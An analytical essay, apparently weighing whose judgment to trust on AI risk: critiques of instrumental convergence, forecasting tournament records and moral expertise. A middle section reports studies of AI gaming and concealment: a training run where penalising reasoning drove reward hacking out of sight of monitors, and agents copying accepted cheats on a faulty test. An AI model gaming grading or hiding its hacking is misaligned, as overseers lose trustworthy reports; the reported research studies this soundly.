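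Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and finds three biases in what it would choose. It would lean toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, resources, new technology or improving its own intelligence. Even the bias toward keeping its desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

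Thorstad argues that the case for worry needs a much stronger claim than Bostrom's. The stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue something like power so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. He has three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem to support this claim.

Avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering people. In the theorem, power is only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want more of it to save the whales.

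Another objection uses what Thorstad calls Dreamland, which replaces the single switched-off state with thousands of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move among these states but never leave them. Dreamland has more options than all the rooms combined, so by the same reasoning most agents should want to go there. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make AI systems safe. If it seems absurd, because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting options is not a good way to predict what agents do.

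Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He places a small positive value on helping an old lady across the street and a large negative value on robbing her. Being able to swap those values on paper doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. The shuffles matter only if training could easily have produced them, and the theorem doesn't model training.

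Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, rescues part of the original idea. He was one of Carlsmith's reviewers and put the overall risk at 3.5%, so he isn't defending an alarming conclusion. He treats an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to the possible outcomes. An agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose a situation that lets it do everything the alternative allows and more. If the new situation widens that range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

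But Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what such an agent will choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 50%, leaving the others at about 17% each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first situation, because it can rule the disaster out. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance is 50% instead of 33%. You can't say which situation gives more power until you know something about what the agent wants.

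Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome they like. Nearly every agent would want such power, unless the alternative is already very good or the agent would have to give up too much in the attempt. He thinks we may learn fairly little from instrumental convergence in a world of many competing powers, like the present one.

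Some writers on the concerned side have accepted part of the criticism. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to show, without assuming that agents' goals are random, that agents have a reason to avoid human override. This would avoid one of Gallow's objections. But it concedes to him that if you know the direction of a motive but not its strength, you have "an incentive, not a prediction".

### Does inventing a concept make you a better judge of it?

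The concerned camp developed the idea of instrumental convergence and discussed it for years before most machine-learning researchers had heard of it. That may be a reason to defer to them, because people who invent a concept usually know what they meant by it and which objections they have already answered. But they are also likely to have found it convincing from the start, and may miss its flaws. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic as a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 another philosopher, Bertrand Russell, wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction.

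Bostrom was too quick to infer what agents would pursue from what would be useful to them, and philosophers who didn't share his conclusion explained the mistake most clearly. But they didn't show that the idea was entirely wrong. Gallow thinks it contains some grains of truth, and Tarsney proved a version of it. Turner and colleagues, who took the worry seriously, stated the limits of their theorem in their paper.

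On the conceptual question, neither camp is better placed than the other. Carlsmith and Thorstad are both much better placed to answer it than a typical respondent to Field's survey, but it would be hard to rank one above the other without first deciding which of them is right. Gallow, Thorstad and Tarsney do agree that what is missing is knowledge of the goals real systems will have. Gallow ends his introduction by calling for "less speculation and more careful empirical work".

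### When a conceptual question becomes an experiment

In 1688 William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight if he became able to see. Philosophers argued about this for three centuries. In 2011 researchers reported tests on five young people in India who had just gained their sight through surgery, and at first they could barely match what they saw to what they had felt. From then on, someone who knew those results was a better judge of the question than a philosopher who didn't. But the researchers knew what to test only because Molyneux had thought of the question.

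Several questions about AI that people could once only reason about can now be tested. Before there were capable AI systems, the best judge of whether a system would hide its faults when punished for them was someone who had thought hard about incentives. Now developers can train a system this way and count how often it hides them. A person who was your superior on such a question ten years ago may be your inferior today if you have read the results and they haven't.

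Thorstad's argument already depends on results like these. He says that language models understand morality too well to take a badly worded goal literally. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone a tumour to speed up the research, as a machine does in one of Stuart Russell's scenarios. The model refused, for sensible moral reasons. This shows that it could recognise the right answer when asked, but it is weaker evidence about what a model will do in the middle of a task, when nobody has raised the moral question.

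Researchers have begun to test instrumental convergence itself. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examines copies of the open language model OLMo-3 saved at different stages of its training. The researchers give the model six kinds of task based on the classic list of convergent goals, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how much instrumentally convergent reasoning it shows. The researchers think the philosophers' criticisms leave the safety concern in place but "change the empirical burden". A test like this measures what a model writes, so it has a similar weakness to Thorstad's question to GPT-4o.

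### Google's accidental penalty

Two experiments from late 2026 looked more directly at behaviour, specifically *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can often catch a hack by reading that reasoning. Developers may be tempted to also penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a hack.

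Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small, non-product training run in which a penalty of this kind accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

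If those signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who tracked the problem by counting hacking-related words would have thought it had more than halved. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

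This is close to what the concerned camp expected. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warned in 2022 that developers who penalise the power-seeking they can see may end up rewarding systems for seeking power discreetly. This also bears on Carlsmith's hope that training strongly against visible power-seeking would help a lot, since a developer could easily mistake concealment for success.

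But a sceptic can fairly reply that the model was penalised for using certain words and stopped using them, which doesn't require a goal of deceiving anyone. Google also noticed the fault in a small run and published it, as people who expect early warnings would predict. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

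The result therefore favours the concerned camp on a narrow question about training but leaves the question about goals open. Someone who had confidently expected the penalty to reduce cheating should trust their own judgment about such penalties less, but they needn't trust it less on whether AI systems will seek power.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test.

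When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

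Vaid considers two explanations, and there is evidence for both. The agents may have taken acceptance as permission, or the record may have shown them a method that worked. Agents working alone with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents in teams, also with an empty record but not told this, cheated in only 4 of 68. Neither group had a method to copy, so the statement about acceptance must have worked in some other way. But many agents also copied cheats marked as rejected, which suggests that having the method mattered too.

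For the concerned camp, the important finding is that a model can follow a rule when tested alone and break it when among other agents. A developer who tests models one at a time would miss this. The finding also weakens Thorstad's inference from what a model says about a case to what it would do, since most of the agents broke a rule they had in front of them.

Sceptics can point to how easily the behaviour changed. One cheating agent led 61 of 80 others to cheat, but the number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning, and to 2 after two warnings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That suggests training can prevent the problem, though perhaps not reliably. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

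Neither camp's main theory predicted the pattern. The agents weren't trying to survive, gather resources or gain power, so the result isn't evidence for instrumental convergence. They also weren't behaving like tools that do as they are told. Vaid expected acceptance to drive the copying because social psychology research shows that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. A social psychologist may be a better guide to how groups of AI agents behave than an engineer or a philosopher of agency.

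*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Sceptics who expect developers to fix faults as they appear will see this as support for their view. But after Google's result, it is reasonable to ask how the testers would know if the models had only become better at cheating unnoticed.

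It is harder to say whether cheating on a small task is evidence of how an agent would behave when much more is at stake. Under Tarsney's exception, instrumental convergence makes its firmest predictions about agents that could gain nearly absolute power, and none of the agents in these experiments could. A sceptic who argues that future models won't seek power because present ones don't is relying on cases where the theory predicts little. Someone in the concerned camp who treats a cheated programming test as a small version of a takeover is relying on the same kind of case.

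### Who runs the experiments

To find out who is superior, it would be better to have people from both camps predict results like Google's and Vaid's before seeing them, as Farah and Brandt did in the earlier example. Once a result is known, either camp can easily say it fits what they expected. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, so outsiders could have made their own predictions alongside Vaid's.

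The people who produce this evidence come from a mix of backgrounds and don't divide neatly into worried philosophers and unworried engineers. Google trains the models it reports on, while Vaid works at Harvard Business School. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a mathematical way to measure which pressures in training make a given trait, such as a tendency to scheme, more common. Apollo is a safety organisation, and its co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, which is also a safety organisation. People who do such work have to know the machine learning well, and they often chose the question because of an argument from the concerned camp. Field found a slight weakness in machine learning among a handful of safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship, but that is little evidence about the people who do this work.

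People who run experiments on how training shapes the behaviour of present systems are probably better placed to judge that question than the typical machine-learning academic or a philosopher who doesn't follow the results. Many of these experimenters are worried about AI, which gives the concerned camp a limited advantage on this subclaim. The advantage is limited because people looking for misbehaviour choose experiments likely to reveal it, so they may know a great deal about how models go wrong and less about how often they do. AI companies have the opposite incentive when they report on their own products.

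Apollo's researchers hope that measurements will provide "common ground" for testing the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject. In their own paper, that common ground covers the method and results, which all seven authors endorse. According to a note, the broader judgments about what this research can do to reduce AI risk are those of Apollo's authors alone.

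## Forecasts: what the track records show

Nobody can yet check Carlsmith's 40% estimate for disempowerment. But people with very different views of the danger also forecast what AI would be able to do within a few years, and you can now score many of those forecasts. AI specialists predicted recent progress somewhat more accurately than superforecasters did, though both groups underestimated it. Accuracy was almost unrelated to how dangerous people thought AI was.

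### The 2022 tournament

The fullest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes two groups with different grounds for claiming knowledge of humanity's future. The specialists had studied subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, while the superforecasters had a record of accuracy only over short periods.

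The 169 participants were split about evenly between the two groups. They made forecasts alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts, and also explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Their estimates of the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity were 12% and 2.1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion. The specialists' 3% is far below the 20% that the concerned participants gave in the Institute's smaller 2023 debate, so AI specialists and the concerned camp can't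 be treated as the same group.

### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
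|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| *Average* | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one surprise than four, and a ratio of about three is only modest evidence that the specialists are better judges. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

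Some of their advantage may also have come from knowing recent news rather than from better judgment. Steinhardt (2023) points out in *AI forecasting two years in* that Google's Minerva model raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50% in July 2022, just as participants were making their first forecasts. The superforecasters' early forecasts gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% by 2024, probably because many of them hadn't heard about Minerva. One participant replied to Steinhardt that they had skipped the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's unpublished score.

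Specialists also did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect their own technology to advance quickly, and in 2022 that expectation happened to be right for AI.

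Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Specialists and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so an outsider would have gained much more from using the median than from choosing the most accurate group.

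### Forecasts made since 2022

Researchers who build AI have underestimated it too. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until around 2027. In 2023 they said 2025, although existing models could arguably already do it.

Steinhardt suspects that experts' accuracy depends on how you ask them. In 2022 he thought experts had underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters had, but he based this on hallway conversations. When experts later made formal forecasts, with a small reward for accuracy, they did better than the generalist forecasters. An engineer's written probability is therefore better evidence than the same engineer's passing remark about what AI will never do.

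The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

The panel has had some of the same trouble. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This was a smaller leap than it sounds, since the test had 15 problems and the model solved five, as a reader pointed out.

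The outcome of a mathematics question was a clearer surprise. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave about 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030, and superforecasters gave almost identical figures. An OpenAI system solved one of the problems in the autumn of 2026, about a year after the survey.

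The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel, had given 40% by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says the biggest influence on him was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. So Mayland, a generalist, beat the median expert largely by deciding how far to trust one expert.

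Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the solution counts by 2030, Mayland will score 0.36 and the median expert 0.63. But the question's rules rely on the body that awards the prize, which waits at least two years after publication. The 2026 solution therefore can't count by 2027, so Mayland's 2% for that date will score better than the panel's 10%, even though the panel was closer to what happened.

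Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress, so you can't correct every forecast by raising it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five AI tests, too low on two, and too high on one.

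The same survey allows a fairer comparison between people who disagree about the future. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the plausible reason that two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI, because one of them thinks the scores are a poor measure of the ability to do real work.

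### When human-level AI will arrive

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters when companies will be able to buy an AI system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

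Panellists chose these dates on the assumption that the milestone happens before 2100, and the median probability of that was 80%. The experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 under that assumption, which amounts to roughly a 40% chance without it. They gave a 75% chance by 2065 under the same assumption, so the chance without it would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

The question also asked when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even ideal reasoners would answer an earlier question of this kind differently from a question about what will happen. For example, you might expect AI to pass the milestone in 2040 but most of the panel not to agree that it had until 2045.

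Wording can shift dates even further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review adds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so definitions don't explain all of the disagreement.

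Superforecasters have shortened their AI timelines faster than specialists since the tournament. In 2022, the median superforecaster gave about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say human-level AI existed by 2050, compared with 46% for the AI specialists, only five of whom answered. By 2026, the superforecasters' dates were slightly earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. The definitions differ, but the large gap between the groups seems to have closed.

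### Why mathematics changed Patel's mind

Some people now expect all this much sooner. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

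He was struck by how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. But his argument depends more on the kind of mathematics involved. AI has been best at well-defined problems where someone can check the answer. As the philosopher Toby Ord points out, there is little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields.

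Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of proofs gives them only part of what they want. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes training more efficient, which they can find out by trying it. A system that keeps combining known ideas and testing the results could therefore make a lot of progress without deep new theory. If it then helped build a better system, several years of progress might happen in one.

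The comparison with mathematics has a weak point. Checking a proof takes little effort and settles whether it is correct, while testing a training method can take a lot of computing power, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the next step as well. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), he says there isn't enough evidence to be confident that AI could speed up AI research many times over with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. He puts the chance of that happening in the next three years at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which makes him a sceptic in this conversation but is still earlier than the panel's date.

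All three men know about the results in mathematics, so those results alone can't settle who is right. The panel answered before the autumn's results, and its members may have changed their views since. Patel has no published forecasting record that would justify simply adopting his date, so an outsider should judge his essay on its argument. Erdil and Kokotajlo have made some predictions that people can check soon. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

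### Whether short-term skill carries over

In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau compared experts who have good records, such as weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters, with those who do badly, such as parole officers and stockbrokers. He concluded that an expert's reliability depends a lot on the task. Experts do well when conditions are fairly stable, similar cases keep coming up, they can break the problem into parts, and they find out whether they were right. They do badly when each case is unique, depends on human behaviour, and gives them no feedback.

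A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether they were right, and does this thousands of times. Predicting AI test scores is harder, but similar tests appear every few months and the answers arrive within a year or two. Human-level AI will arrive only once, and nobody forecasting it has seen a close precedent.

Estimates of extinction risk are even harder to check. The specialists gave humanity a 97% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%. If humanity survives, that result would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1, so even 74 years of waiting would barely help you decide between the two estimates.

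Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala applied Shanteau's conditions to AI in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They collected 95 past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted one another considerably. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', but Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column, and they agreed. Most of the predictions also predate capable systems with measurable trends, so they are a poor guide to how well people can forecast now.

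Forecasting skill holds up over periods longer than a day. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions with forecast periods ranging from hours to years. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. These results give some reason to trust forecasts for 2028, but very little reason to trust forecasts for 2100.

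AI systems now show why accuracy on short-term questions isn't enough to make someone an authority on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes systems that match superforecasters on such questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found ten professional forecasters ahead of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin well within chance. If this accuracy were enough, you would have to defer to AI systems about whether AI will kill everyone.

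The tournament's organisers compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The test could have missed a weak relationship, since the questions covered only a few years and many weren't about AI. More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom says that human-level AI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%.

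### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm

If you don't follow AI closely, both specialists and superforecasters are your superiors on what it will be able to do in the next few years. The public's much lower scores are good evidence for that. Specialists had a real but small advantage over superforecasters in 2022, and the two groups look like peers on more recent questions. You would do best to take the median of many forecasts from both and compare it with the current trend.

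You should also start by treating superforecasters as peers on when human-level AI will arrive. The case for making an exception is strongest for people who have repeatedly underestimated progress and haven't changed their forecasts. Superforecasters as a group have changed theirs a good deal, so that case doesn't apply to them.

Correcting the superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress would, by itself, raise their estimate of the danger only slightly. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave about a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2100, on the Bostrom question, and a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. If extinction would require human-level AI, these figures imply about a 0.5% chance of extinction once such AI exists. Raising the 75% to 100% would therefore raise the overall risk only from 0.38% to about 0.5%. The specialists' forecasts imply about a 3.4% chance of extinction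 once human-level AI exists, so almost all of the gap between the two groups is about what would happen after it arrived. Faster progress could increase that later risk too, by leaving less time to prepare, but you would need a separate argument for how much.

Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds about what AI will be able to do without becoming more worried than the experts. They now expect advances in AI slightly earlier than the experts do, yet 70% of them expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts.

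Nobody has any results to compare on catastrophic harm, so you can't use the track record to rank either group above the other or to conclude that they are equally reliable. You might still prefer one group's estimate because of its arguments.

A few forecasts about nearer dangers can already be checked. Epoch AI's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the true figure was about 0.6%. So a fairly worried group underestimated one danger and overestimated the public's reaction. If that happened often, it would count against people who expect early warnings to prompt a strong response. But these are only two questions, and OpenAI's rating covers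 only what a model could help someone do. Forecasting actual harm would also require predicting who would misuse that help and whether anyone would stop them.

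## Value judgments: whether anyone should defer

A forecasting record can't show who is right about values. People who agreed on exactly what AI would do over the next century could still disagree about how bad it would be and how much risk was worth taking. Only about a tenth of the root disagreements in *Why They Disagree* were about values, but you can't decide what to do about AI without settling some of those.

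### Where values enter the argument

Carlsmith's last premise is that if AI systems permanently took power from nearly everyone, the future would lose most of its value. Whether this is true depends partly on what the AI systems would do and partly on what you think makes a future good. The systems might kill everyone, or they might keep people healthy and comfortable but give them no say in anything. People can reasonably disagree about whether a comfortable life without power would be a catastrophe.

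Two podcast guests in *Why They Disagree* argued that value may depend on consciousness, in which case a world without consciousness would be worthless. It would then matter a great deal whether the AI systems that replaced us were conscious. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that support for letting AI replace humanity has gradually grown, and that some supporters explicitly oppose human suffering in the process.

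Values also determine how much weight to give people who don't exist yet. Suppose a safety programme would reduce the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000, and a health programme would certainly save 2 million lives. If you count only the 8 billion people alive now, the safety programme saves 800,000 lives on average, fewer than the health programme. If humanity would otherwise have 800 billion descendants, and you count them as much as people alive now, the safety programme saves another 80 million on average. You might reject that calculation if you think, like some of the philosophers Thorstad cites, that extra people don't make the world better or that our descendants might suffer.

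None of the six premises covers how much risk is acceptable. Two people could agree that an AI project has a 2% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of curing most cancers. One of them, who has cancer, might want to go ahead, while the other might think nobody is entitled to take that chance with everyone else's lives.

### Answers to Carlsmith's last premise

The table gives the answers from *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and Carlsmith's own. Wallace gave no figure. An anonymous computer scientist gave a figure far below 0.1%, but may have misread the premise.

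| Who | Chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Nanda, Thorstad | 98% |
| Carlsmith, Lifland | 95% |
| Levinstein | 90% |
| Tarsney | 80% |
| Garfinkel | 75% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 70% |
| Aschenbrenner | 50% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 40% |

Reviewers with low overall estimates tended to give lower figures here too, but Thorstad (0.00002% overall) gave the same figure as Kokotajlo (65% overall).

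Tarsney thought it plausible that in some of these scenarios, people should have given AI systems power and didn't. For example, if the systems were conscious and had a fair claim to political rights, their taking power might partly correct an injustice. Carlsmith agrees that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right. But he wants people to choose it knowingly, and his premise is about losing power unintentionally.

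Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, expects that people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and would probably win, so any AI that did take over would probably be only slightly misaligned, such as one that maximises GDP and neglects opera. He thinks the most likely result would be something like "your disfavored political party taking over". He also thinks AI systems might have better values than we do. Evolution is crude but still produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so training might too, and a smarter system might be more likely to know what is right.

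Aschenbrenner had already excluded most slightly misaligned systems from his disempowerment figure, so his 50% seems to depend mainly on the hope that AI would have better values.

Carlsmith replied that people would usually lose power because they couldn't prevent it, however much they wanted to. He also doubted that a system trained to maximise clicks on a website would develop anything like human morality. He thought it would pursue something unrelated to what people care about, and that this would be enough to ruin the future, though he didn't expect the system to be evil.

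Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, explains why he hadn't moved far toward the superforecasters' figures. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, he wasn't sure how far to trust them on long-term questions, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people are less worried than he is. He is even less inclined to defer on the last premise, because he considers it "substantially a matter of philosophy/ethics rather than empirical forecasting".

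That is a good reason not to adopt the superforecasters' values, since being good at predicting elections doesn't make someone a good judge of what matters. But part of the premise is factual. Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner disagree about what training would make AI systems want and whether people could stop them. If some superforecasters gave low figures because they expect AI systems to treat people well, Carlsmith needs a different reason to disregard them.

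### Whether some people are better judges of right and wrong

Carlsmith might instead defer to someone who knows more about ethics. In the mid-twentieth century, several leading British philosophers denied that moral philosophers could offer this kind of guidance. A. J. Ayer thought it silly and presumptuous for a philosopher to pose as a champion of virtue.

Peter Singer's *Moral Experts* (1972) argues against this view. To decide whether to eat meat, Singer says, it helps to know how much animals can suffer, how farmers raise and slaughter them, and how a vegetarian diet affects health. You then have to combine these facts with your moral views and allow for the bias of wanting to eat meat. He concludes that someone who knows moral arguments well and has plenty of time to gather information should reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone who lacks that knowledge and time.

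Much of Singer's work shows people that their moral beliefs conflict. Suppose you think future people don't count, but also that it would be wrong to bury nuclear waste where it will poison a town in 300 years. A philosopher can point out that these beliefs are hard to reconcile, but Singer (2015) acknowledges in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* that you could give up either one. So philosophers' skill is a good reason to listen to their arguments, but a weaker reason to adopt their conclusions.

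*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports that, in a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority believed moral expertise exists and thought philosophical training helps people acquire it. But philosophers aren't neutral judges of how useful their training is. In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011), David Archard argues that moral theories have to start from common-sense morality, which non-philosophers know just as well as philosophers do.

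Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents a problem for anyone who believes in moral facts. If such facts exist, deferring to a better judge of them should be as normal as deferring to a doctor. But it would be strange to stop eating meat only because an expert told you it was wrong, without having any idea why.

One explanation is that nobody can check who the moral experts are. You can only compare their opinions with other moral opinions, since they have no equivalent of the weather against which to test a forecast. Michael Cholbi argues that even the conditions for being a moral expert depend on a moral theory. A utilitarian and a Catholic priest, for example, would probably recommend different experts on euthanasia. Ann and Beth had much the same problem when they tried to rank each other on abortion.

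According to the Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?*, McGrath concludes that we should treat everyone as a peer on moral questions. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* uses peerhood to explain why moral deference seems suspicious, since you wouldn't normally replace your own opinion with a peer's. If the superforecasters are Carlsmith's moral peers, he shouldn't adopt their 40%, but on Elga's view he should still move toward it. Sherman denies that everyone is a moral peer, because we can sometimes recognise bias about moral questions just as we do about factual ones. For example, someone who owns shares in an AI company has a motive to find its risks acceptable.

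David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that you have a duty to minimise your risk of doing wrong, and that this can require you to defer on moral questions to someone more likely to be right. He imagines supporting one war after another and later regretting it, while a friend judges each one correctly from the start. He concludes that he should trust the friend's judgment about the next war.

Enoch thinks deference still seems wrong because moral judgments normally involve emotions about the particular situation. If you refuse to join in a cruel joke only because an expert told you it was wrong, you lack the sympathy for the victim that a decent person would feel.

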